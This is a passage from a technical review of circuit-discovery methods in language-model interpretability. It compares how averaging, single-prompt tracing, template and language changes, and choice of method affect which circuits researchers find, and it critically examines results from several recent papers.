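In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested whether averaging really does merge mechanisms. They mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and extracted one circuit from the mixture. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model has to remember what is where. For example, a prompt might put some medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ask for the contents of box D. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits made of the top 5% of connections:

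| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition, but the circuit from the mixture of both tasks works for both. This circuit is mostly a union of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that all the prompts in a dataset share a mechanism.

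With EAP-IG, the mixed circuits were reasonably faithful to both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With the simpler version of edge attribution, they were not in two of nine combinations. In one of those two, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging can also leave most of a mechanism out of the circuit.

### Transfer between 32 versions of four tasks

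Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, with 600 prompts per version for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. They compared versions that differ in only one respect, such as the number of items in a list, and left out tasks that a model performs badly. This gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

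For each pair of task versions, researchers tested whether each version's circuit could replace the other's. The table shows how many pairs had circuits that transferred in both directions, in only one, and in neither.

| Task | Example of a change between versions | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name identification | "Mary" and "John" become "Person X" and "Person Y" | 3 | 14 | 4 |
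| Entity binding | The question is about the eighth item, not the first | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | "10 + 50 =" becomes a question in words | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | The model has to match a longer pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures is in Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuit for the first of eight items has a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the last item. The circuit found on those last-item questions reaches 0.93. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but its table lists 0.80.) The first-item circuit's score drops sharply between the seventh item, where it is still 0.68, and the eighth, so the model may process the last item differently because it comes immediately before the question. All three entity-binding pairs that fail in both directions also involve the last item.

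In the opposite direction, the last-item circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first item, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

### What counts as a failure

The totals mostly describe one task, because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Many of the one-way transfers in entity binding may reflect differences in circuit quality rather than mechanism. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of three items scores only 0.41 on its own prompts, and it does worse than the native circuit on every other list length. Every other circuit scores at least 0.82 on the three-item prompts. All six pairs with the three-item version are therefore one-way transfers, but the simplest explanation is that its circuit is incomplete.

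The threshold for failure, which is the variation from resampling the test prompts, is also low for some tasks. For addition, it is only 0.01 to 0.03, so the two one-way transfers there come from shortfalls of at most 0.03. The threshold doesn't include variation in the circuits themselves, because the researchers kept each circuit fixed while they resampled. A new set of 600 prompts would produce a somewhat different circuit, with a different score. Circuits from two halves of the same version have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58.

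The criterion can also be too lenient, because it has no upper limit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for eight-item lists scores 1.98 on two-item lists, meaning it produces almost twice the full model's effect. This is a poor match, but it still counts as a successful transfer.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but some of them are marginal. In Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about the third item, the last-item circuit scores 0.96 and the native circuit 1.08. This counts as a failure, even though the last-item circuit is closer to the full model. In two other pairs, one of the failing circuits still scores above 0.9.

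The change from names to letters is more convincing, because each version's circuit fails on the other version in all three models, with shortfalls of 0.08 to 0.27. The borrowed circuits still have faithfulness scores of 0.56 to 0.79. Each model probably uses many of the same connections for both versions, along with some that differ.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, then extracting a circuit from each group. For each prompt, they score every connection and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then compress these sets to 20 dimensions and group them with a standard clustering algorithm, which is not given the task or version.

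When the dataset contained several tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. The method was less reliable within tasks. It mostly separated the two versions in the seven pairs that fail in both directions, but the clusters' circuits were clearly specialised in only four. For the other pairs, these circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers also had to specify the number of versions, because the algorithm's estimate was usually far too high.

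A clean split between clusters doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In Llama, the clustering algorithm perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, yet the circuits for these versions are equally faithful, to two decimal places, on either kind of sum. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses that still need testing.

### Making circuits more stable

Circuits also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), repeated estimates of a circuit with EAP-IG overlapped by 0.64 to 0.89 on average, depending on the model and task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of this instability to how EAP-IG combines its gradients.

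If the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the original in K steps, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a signal by the average gradient:

(a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during the same step:

Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

In the example from their proof, a signal rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The signal adds 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the output, because the output doesn't respond to it during its largest rise. CEAP gives exactly this score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. It would therefore rank this connection above one that steadily adds 1 to the output, even though the steady one contributes more.

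Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks connections correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real transformers also combine signals in other ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for them. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset and compared the resulting circuits. Across three tasks and four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. They weren't consistently more faithful, so CEAP's main benefit is stability.

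### Two groups of templates in GPT-2 small

Wu and colleagues used the more stable method to study subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits overlapped substantially within each of two groups but shared almost no connections across the groups. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on name identification. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports a similar pattern on name identification with another method.

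The position of the noun that determines the verb could explain the two groups. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", that noun comes early, so attention heads have to bring the information that it is plural to the last token. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb has to agree with "parent", which is already the last token. Both prompts test the same rule of grammar, but only the first requires the model to move information between positions. If this explanation is right, the circuits differ because the prompts require different computations, and changing only the wording might have much less effect.

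Wu and colleagues tested whether the circuits for these two prompts are interchangeable. The circuits have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.13. The scores below are the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one:

| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

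The negative score doesn't establish their conclusion that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction on the second prompt. Connections outside the circuit keep their signals from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit with no connections would therefore get the same score as the corrupted prompt, which is probably negative too. The borrowed circuit may have had little effect, but the published table omits the score needed to check this.

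The result for the first prompt suggests that circuits with few connections in common can still reproduce much of each other's effect. The borrowed circuit kept most of the preference for the correct verb, and its faithfulness is at least 0.73 if the corrupted prompt favours the wrong verb, as it should.

### Whether sparse models merge their circuits

Some researchers train models in which most weights are zero, because these sparse models have smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues asked whether these circuits are smaller because a sparse model uses one circuit for all templates. They compared sparse and ordinary models trained on Python code on two tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif".

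Sparse models still used different circuits for different templates of the same task. In the sparse and ordinary models with the most similar overall performance, the average overlap between templates on the quotation task was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the other task, it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between the two tasks. A model with fewer connections may have to reuse them for unrelated purposes, which would raise the overlap without giving the task a single circuit.

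### Whether a complete task circuit is out of reach

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since different templates use different circuits and the number of templates is unlimited. They warn that researchers who edit a circuit found on known templates can't be sure how the edit will affect new ones. The warning is reasonable, but the broader conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because an unlimited number of templates could share a small number of circuits, as the two groups in GPT-2 small suggest. Researchers would then need to find those few circuits and work out which prompts use each one.

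The pairs that transfer in both directions also count against the broader conclusion. In the experiments of Rai and colleagues, all nine pairs for sequence completion transferred both ways, and the addition circuits were almost interchangeable. In entity binding, however, the position of the item and the length of the list both affect how well a circuit transfers. A single circuit may therefore be realistic for some tasks but not others.

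Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that they can't replace each other. The circuits for adding two and three numbers overlap by only 0.36, but they transfer almost perfectly. Over all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for those that transfer in both directions, 0.55 for those that transfer in one direction and 0.45 for those that transfer in neither. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) tests transfer directly for this reason. Wu and colleagues rely mainly on overlap, so their results show that the highest-scoring connections change with the template, but not that each template needs its own circuit.

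Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, used a different approach to look for a circuit that covers several templates. They studied how models detect mistakes in simple arithmetic problems. They wrote eight templates with different sentence structures, found a circuit for each, and kept the connections that appeared in enough of the eight. When the mistake was in the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," 53 connections appeared in all eight of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's circuits, and these alone were almost perfectly faithful on average. When the mistake was in the sum itself, they had to include connections that appeared in at least five of the eight circuits, which gave 245 connections with an average faithfulness of about 1.

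The 53 connections avoid the problem that Rai and colleagues found with mixed datasets, because each connection ranks highly for every template. The looser circuit could still combine mechanisms from different templates. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested these circuits on the same templates used to find them. Researchers could check whether the common circuit works on unseen templates by building it from seven templates and testing it on the eighth.

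### Prompts without an instruction

Most of the prompts in these two studies contain no instruction. The model only has to continue a sentence such as "John gave a drink to", and GPT-2 small was not trained to follow instructions. These prompts have no end-of-instruction state that could select a circuit, so the results don't directly test instruction vectors.

Many of the versions change the query rather than the way the prompt states the task. Asking about the eighth item in a list instead of the first, for example, changes the query. An instruction vector could set up the general computation while the query determines which components complete it. The selector claim allows for this, since it is about what happens when the task changes and the query stays fixed. The results are a stronger objection to the simpler idea that each task has one circuit, which the vector switches on.

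The addition questions come closest to rewording a single instruction. "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?" ask for the same operation in different words. In Llama, the circuits for three such wordings had faithfulness scores of 0.96 to 1.03 on one another's prompts, as one would expect if the wording didn't affect which circuit the model uses. But the original and corrupted prompts both ask for addition and differ only in their numbers, so the method would miss components that recognise the operation.

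Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, did compare prompts with a written instruction to prompts with three worked examples. CodeLlama-13B had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". Instead of scoring each connection separately, they trained a set of switches to remove as many connections as possible while preserving the model's output. The instruction circuit kept 1,041 of 3.9 million connections and the example circuit kept 1,464, and they had 653 in common. The table shows their accuracy:

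| Circuit | Prompts with an instruction | Prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Example circuit | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Shared connections only | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The example circuit does almost as well on instruction prompts as the instruction circuit. On example prompts, the instruction circuit's accuracy is 12.8 points below the example circuit's. If "True" and "False" are equally common, guessing would give 50%, so the instruction circuit loses about a third of the example circuit's advantage over guessing. The two kinds of prompt apparently share much of the computation, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that instructions and examples have heads in common. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't insert a task representation from one kind of prompt into the other, so both kinds may use the shared connections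 without a common vector that selects them.

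## Tracing circuits one prompt at a time

Averaging over a dataset can merge mechanisms that the model never uses together. One way to avoid this is to trace a circuit for each prompt and compare the circuits afterwards. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues do this by working out which earlier signals made each attention head attend where it did. The path tracing in OLMo-2 left those causes out because it treated attention weights as fixed. Franco, Rohr and colleagues mainly test their method on the name-identification task, usually called indirect object identification, for which a detailed circuit already existed.

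### The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to trace this behaviour back from the output, and found 26 heads that do most of the work in three steps:

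1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads copy this information from the second "John".
3. Name-mover heads at "to" use the information to avoid "John", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

One of the three name movers is head 9 in layer 9, or 9.9 for short.

The information copied in step 2 includes both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the step 1 heads with outputs from sentences where the position differed. The model's preference for the right name fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect.

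The circuit's 26 heads retain 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. But when the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also didn't explain the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer. Because they averaged over 15 templates, they couldn't tell whether the model handles every sentence the same way.

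### From a head's attention to its causes

Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, starts from the matrix Ω that determines a head's attention scores. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, splits Ω into a sum of simple parts:

Ω = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

The score that a head at position i gives to position j is then

Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

where σₖ is a fixed strength. Each term pairs a direction on the attending side, uₖ, with one on the attended side, vₖ. If uₖ meant "looking for a name" and vₖ meant "is a name", this term would be large when the final "to" contained the first and "Mary" contained the second. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

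Because the residual stream is a sum, each term splits further into one contribution per earlier component. ACC++ treats every combination of a component and a direction as a candidate signal. It estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then removes candidates, starting with the largest estimated effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals it traces. It searches separately for the attending side and the attended side.

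For the English sentences, the threshold is 2.5 times an equal share of attention, or 25% with ten tokens. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a score of 4 and the other nine tokens a score of 0, so that "Mary" receives 86% of its attention. One earlier head contributes 3 of the 4 points and another contributes 1. Removing the larger contribution lowers the share to 23%, below the threshold, so the search stops and keeps only that contribution. A candidate that added 2 points to all ten tokens would not count, because it wouldn't change the attention weights.

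The method starts with the components that directly raise the right answer's logit. For the attention heads among them, it finds the signals that account for their attention, then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals. It needs only a single forward pass and no corrupted prompt. For GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Removing the traced signals from the running model changed its performance on the task much more than removing random signals did, which is evidence that the traced signals affect the answer as well as the heads' attention.

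### Which sentences share a circuit

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. When the answer is Mary, one order is "Mary and John" and the other is "John and Mary". They traced every sentence that a model completed correctly, described each circuit as a set of connections with their directions, and grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap.

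GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and within each cluster the prompt's wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters based on wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated the circuits cleanly.

Other methods also find variation on this task. Wu and colleagues found circuits that depend on the template, but in GPT-2 small even their circuits with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the total, missed the faithfulness target they had set. For GPT-2, the clustering method of Rai and colleagues put sentences with two people, sentences with three people and sentences with letters for names into separate groups.

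Prompts in separate clusters can still share most of a circuit. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia circuits for two wordings that the clustering separates, "working at the store" and "commuting to the station". Most of the heads were the same and received nearly the same signals. One difference was a head that responds to the repeated "to" in the second wording, where "to the station" comes before "gave a stack to". This looks like an addition to a common circuit, apparently because the model needs an extra step to tell the two uses of "to" apart.

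### One head with different signals

In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 is part of the typical circuit for both name orders, but the signals it receives at the final "to" in the two orders have negative cosine similarity.

To find out what the signals represent, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the texts in which each one is strongest. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". The texts that activate this signal most strongly include "y" after "x" in computer code and "IRS-2" after "IRS-1" in a medical article, so "second item in a pair" is a plausible description.

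When the answer is the first of the two names, as Justin is in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", head 9.9 can't pick it out as the second item. According to the descriptions, the head relies instead on more general cues, such as whether a token completes a sequence or belongs to a structure that mirrors an earlier one. Under both name orders, it also uses a signal that marks the answer as a proper noun. Franco and colleagues conclude that the two orders feed the same head through different mechanisms.

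Part of this difference may have a simpler explanation in the 2022 circuit. Head 8.6 is one of the S-inhibition heads, which send the name movers a signal for where the repeated name first occurred, and that position changes with the name order. If "first" and "second" are opposite values of one signal, head 9.9 would receive opposite inputs from the same circuit, as it would if a shared circuit took a parameter. Wang and colleagues' experiments support this, because the name and position signals together account for the full average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names.

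But a reversed signal alone can't explain the two clusters, because the clustering records which directions a component uses and ignores the sign of the signal. Some of the traced connections or directions must also differ, although small changes around the threshold could account for some of these differences. Researchers could test the parameter account by recording the signals that head 9.9 receives under one order and inserting them under the other. If the head switched to the other name without any change to the rest of the circuit, those signals would be enough to redirect it.

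### The same sentences in four languages

Franco and colleagues also traced circuits for 800 sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, in Gemma-2 2B and the multilingual model mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in every language, but the signals between them were only partly the same. In mGPT, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so sentences with the same name order shared some signals across languages. In Gemma, circuits grouped only by language.

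More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between circuits correlated with published measures of grammatical distance (0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma) and of common ancestry (0.88 and 0.84). But four languages give only six pairs, and in Gemma four other measures of language distance showed no significant correlation. Some of the difference between the languages' circuits probably comes from vocabulary. "Gave" and "deu" have different embeddings, so they could send signals along different directions even if the model used the same procedure for both.

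These results are relevant to instruction vectors because translation is an extreme form of rewording. They show that components can stay almost the same across wordings while the signals between them change. They don't show what changing an instruction would do, because none of these sentences contains an instruction.

### What ACC++ leaves out

A lower threshold gives a larger circuit. Franco and colleagues chose the threshold based on the distribution of attention weights, using 2.5 times an equal share for the English test and 1.5 times for the multilingual one. Repeating the clustering at several thresholds would show how much the groups depend on this choice.

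ACC++ can identify an MLP block as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what made the block produce it. It also explains where a head attends, but not where the content it copies came from. This is a serious gap for indirect object identification because the S-inhibition heads in the 2022 circuit depend mainly on content that earlier heads wrote at the second "John". A method that follows only the causes of attention could miss those links, including the origin of the position signal.

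The descriptions of the signals are the weakest part of the evidence. To score them on a large scale, the researchers used one model to describe each signal and another to judge whether the description fitted 20 texts that activate it strongly and 20 random ones. The descriptions fitted the strongly activating texts significantly better for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. This is a low bar, and the judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, when guessing would give 0.5. The descriptions in the comparison of name orders came from a stronger model but didn't go through this scoring. The negative similarity between the signals is better evidence than the descriptions because it doesn't depend on them.

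### Finding a circuit for a single question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for a small set of connections that reproduces a model's answer to one question. They found that circuits made for a single prompt fit it worse than a circuit averaged over a dataset, the opposite of what one would expect. With 1,000 connections, about 3% of those in GPT-2 small, an averaged circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on indirect object identification. Circuits found on single sentences recovered less than 50% on average when tested on those same sentences.

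One reason they give is that gradients from one input are noisy, so a connection that carries irrelevant information can get a high score by chance. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect. The other reason is that EAP-IG scores each connection separately, which ignores how connections work together. Using more gradient steps didn't solve either problem.

Exam questions are even harder to trace. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did better than random ones only when they included about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 connections.

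Single prompts also make ordinary faithfulness scores unstable. On one marketing question, the model's preference for the right answer was −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on a corrupted version, while the circuit's was 0.10. Ordinary faithfulness is 2.15, because the circuit's gain over the corrupted version is about twice the model's. Wu and Barez therefore use

1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M′)|, 1)

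where m(M′) is the full model's result on the corrupted prompt. The score is 1 for a perfect match and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. Here it is 0, since the circuit misses the model's result by 0.14 and the model's entire gain is only 0.12.

Wu and colleagues report the same instability in GPT-2 small. For one sentence about subject–verb agreement, a circuit with 31 connections had a relative error of 0.27, but the error rose to around 80 as they added more connections. Errors this large usually came from prompts where the original and corrupted versions gave almost the same result, so calculating the score meant dividing by a number near zero. A very bad score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model processes that prompt differently.

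Wu and Barez use paraphrases to find better circuits. They have GPT-4o reword a question in nine ways. They then rank the connections separately for the original and each rewording, build a circuit from each ranking, test all ten circuits on the original question, and keep the best. On MMLU, circuits chosen this way with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average score of about 0.6. Circuits built from only the original question needed about 200,000 connections to reach that level. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 connections gave a score of 0.4.

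Choosing the best of ten circuits raises the score somewhat by luck, but luck can't explain most of the gain. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on the astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. Averaging the scores over all ten versions didn't help. Adding random noise to the original scores sometimes produced good small circuits too, though paraphrasing worked better, so the paraphrases seem to help partly by providing slightly different rankings to try. A circuit found on one wording can evidently work on another, but this doesn't prove that the model uses exactly that circuit for both.

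For one sentence in the indirect object task, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of about 500 connections each. One came from averaged scores, one from the sentence itself and five from other sentences in the dataset, which served as paraphrases. All seven shared 66 connections. Another 23 were in every circuit except the one from the sentence itself, probably because the scores are noisy. So two prompts could produce rather different circuits even if the model processed them the same way.

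### What a list of heads can hide

The same heads can be active even when the computation changes. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 would be listed as active for both name orders, although it receives very different signals under each. In Gemma, heads 1.4 and 8.1 are in the typical circuits for two wordings whose clusters overlap, but the signals they receive under one wording are almost unrelated to those they receive under the other.

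The list of heads can also change while the computation stays much the same. In GPT-2 small, head 3.2 receives nearly the same signal under one name order as head 4.7 does under the other, so different heads may perform the same function. The backup name movers are a more extreme case, because they take over the copying only when the usual heads are missing.

Franco and colleagues separated the templates better when they compared connections instead of components, and better still when they included the directions of the signals. But finer descriptions give two circuits more ways to differ, so some of the extra separation may reflect differences in the templates' wording rather than in the procedure.

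The maps of head activity in OLMo-2 show which heads are active, but not what they do. Even if the same late heads are active for "state the antonym" and "state the comparative", the instruction could change what they respond to, and different heads could be doing the same work. ACC++ could help by tracing why the late heads attend to "tall" under each instruction, and whether the signals that cause this come from the end of the instruction. But it would also need a way to trace copied content, because a head could attend to "tall" for the same reasons in both cases and pass on different information about it.

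## How the method of measurement affects the variation found

Li and Subramani examined how the level of detail affects the circuits that researchers find. They traced the same prompts twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

### Whole components and single neurons

They studied five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to four billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of those 1,000 circuits.

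Their measure of consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, the share is 87.5%. Their measure of specificity compares two kinds of damage to the same task:

specificity gap = accuracy lost after ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost after ablating another task's circuit

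If the model loses 60 points on addition without the addition circuit and an average of 50 without one of the other circuits, the gap is 10 points. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP).

| Unit and method | Median share that recurs | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
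| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component results fit poorly with the selector claim. If addition and science questions use mostly the same heads and blocks, a task representation has little to select among them. The neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit has 2,242. A task representation and the query could still together help determine which neurons become active, but the task would then have no single circuit of neurons.

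Using units other than neurons may not solve the problem. Li and Subramani also tried features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network extracts. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Tasks can also share components but use them differently. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects, whose circuit is similar but leaves some parts inactive. Making those parts behave as they do in indirect object identification raised accuracy on the coloured objects task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

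### Why the component circuits look so similar

Part of the similarity comes from how EAP-IG ranks components. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains 24 components. On average, 20 to 24 of these are MLP blocks, depending on the task. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, however different the tasks are.

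The ablation test has a related weakness. Setting most of a model's MLP blocks to zero would probably ruin its performance on any task, and once accuracy is as low as it can get, no gap between circuits can appear. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads, and the circuits for two tasks overlap by only 45–49% on average, but they still include most of the MLP blocks. The near-zero gaps are therefore weak evidence about attention heads, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues used as their proxy for circuits.

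Li and Subramani partly addressed this by ablating only the components in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. The selector claim predicts this kind of selective damage, at least in one direction.

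The neurons may also appear specific to a task because each task has its own prompt format, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =". Neurons that recur over 1,000 such prompts could respond to the format rather than the task. This seems to happen with indirect object identification, where ablating the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Ablating the 256 recurring features in Gemma 2 2B also had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features divided the probability of the right name by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the ones that pick out the name differ between examples.

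### When the method changes the circuit

For the same task and model, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 on average. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

RelP treats attention weights as constants when it calculates its gradients, as the path tracing in OLMo-2 did. Its scores therefore leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend, which EAP-IG's scores include. If a task representation selects a circuit by redirecting attention, RelP could miss the connection through which it does so.

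Comparisons within one method can still be useful. Under both methods, the two sets of science questions had very similar component circuits, as one would expect. But an overlap measured in one study can't serve as the baseline for a study that used a different method.

The circuit found can vary even when the method stays the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ACDC, a search that goes through a model's connections and removes those that barely affect the output. They shuffled the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer, an order that has no bearing on how the model works. With the removal threshold unchanged, the circuits for indirect object identification had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every run.

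The settings of a method also affect the variation found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet varied how EAP-IG and related methods combine gradients and replace signals. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, their most typical circuit had seven connections, and one variant's circuit had 448. The Jaccard overlap between the two was 0.016, or 7/448, which is the value that results if the larger circuit contains all seven connections of the smaller one. Because Jaccard overlap is low whenever two circuits differ greatly in size, researchers should compare circuits of the same size or also report how much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one.

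### New data and new wordings

Méloux and colleagues also measured how EAP-IG circuits change with the data. On average across all the tasks and models they tested, circuits overlapped by 0.56 when they resampled a dataset with replacement (a bootstrap), 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind, and 0.80 when they reworded the prompts.

These averages seem to show that rewording changes a circuit much less than a bootstrap does. However, the researchers didn't reword the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the averages cover different tasks. These are the overlaps for the combinations with results for all three:

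| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The bootstrap is probably the wrong baseline. On indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with about 15% for the circuits from new datasets and reworded prompts. Resampling alone shouldn't quadruple the error. More likely, the bootstrap started from a different dataset, on which EAP-IG worked badly.

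New datasets provide a better baseline. Rewording an indirect-object prompt changes the circuit about as much as drawing new examples does. This is more reassuring than the results for judging prompts, where rewording often changed the circuit more than splitting the data did. The results for choosing a later year vary too much to support a conclusion.

Many of these circuits are also very small, so a difference of a few connections changes the overlap a lot. If two circuits have seven connections each and share five, their overlap is only 5/9, or 0.56. Small circuits can also look perfectly stable. GPT-2 small has an overlap of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement under both the bootstrap and the new datasets, but its circuit for that task appears to consist of a single connection.

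Another of their analyses more directly distinguishes variation in the model from variation added by the method. They ablated connections in GPT-2 small, measured the exact effect on each prompt, and compared these effects with the estimates from edge attribution patching. The exact effects varied between prompts, so part of the variation comes from the model. The estimates varied more relative to their average, so the approximation also adds some variation.

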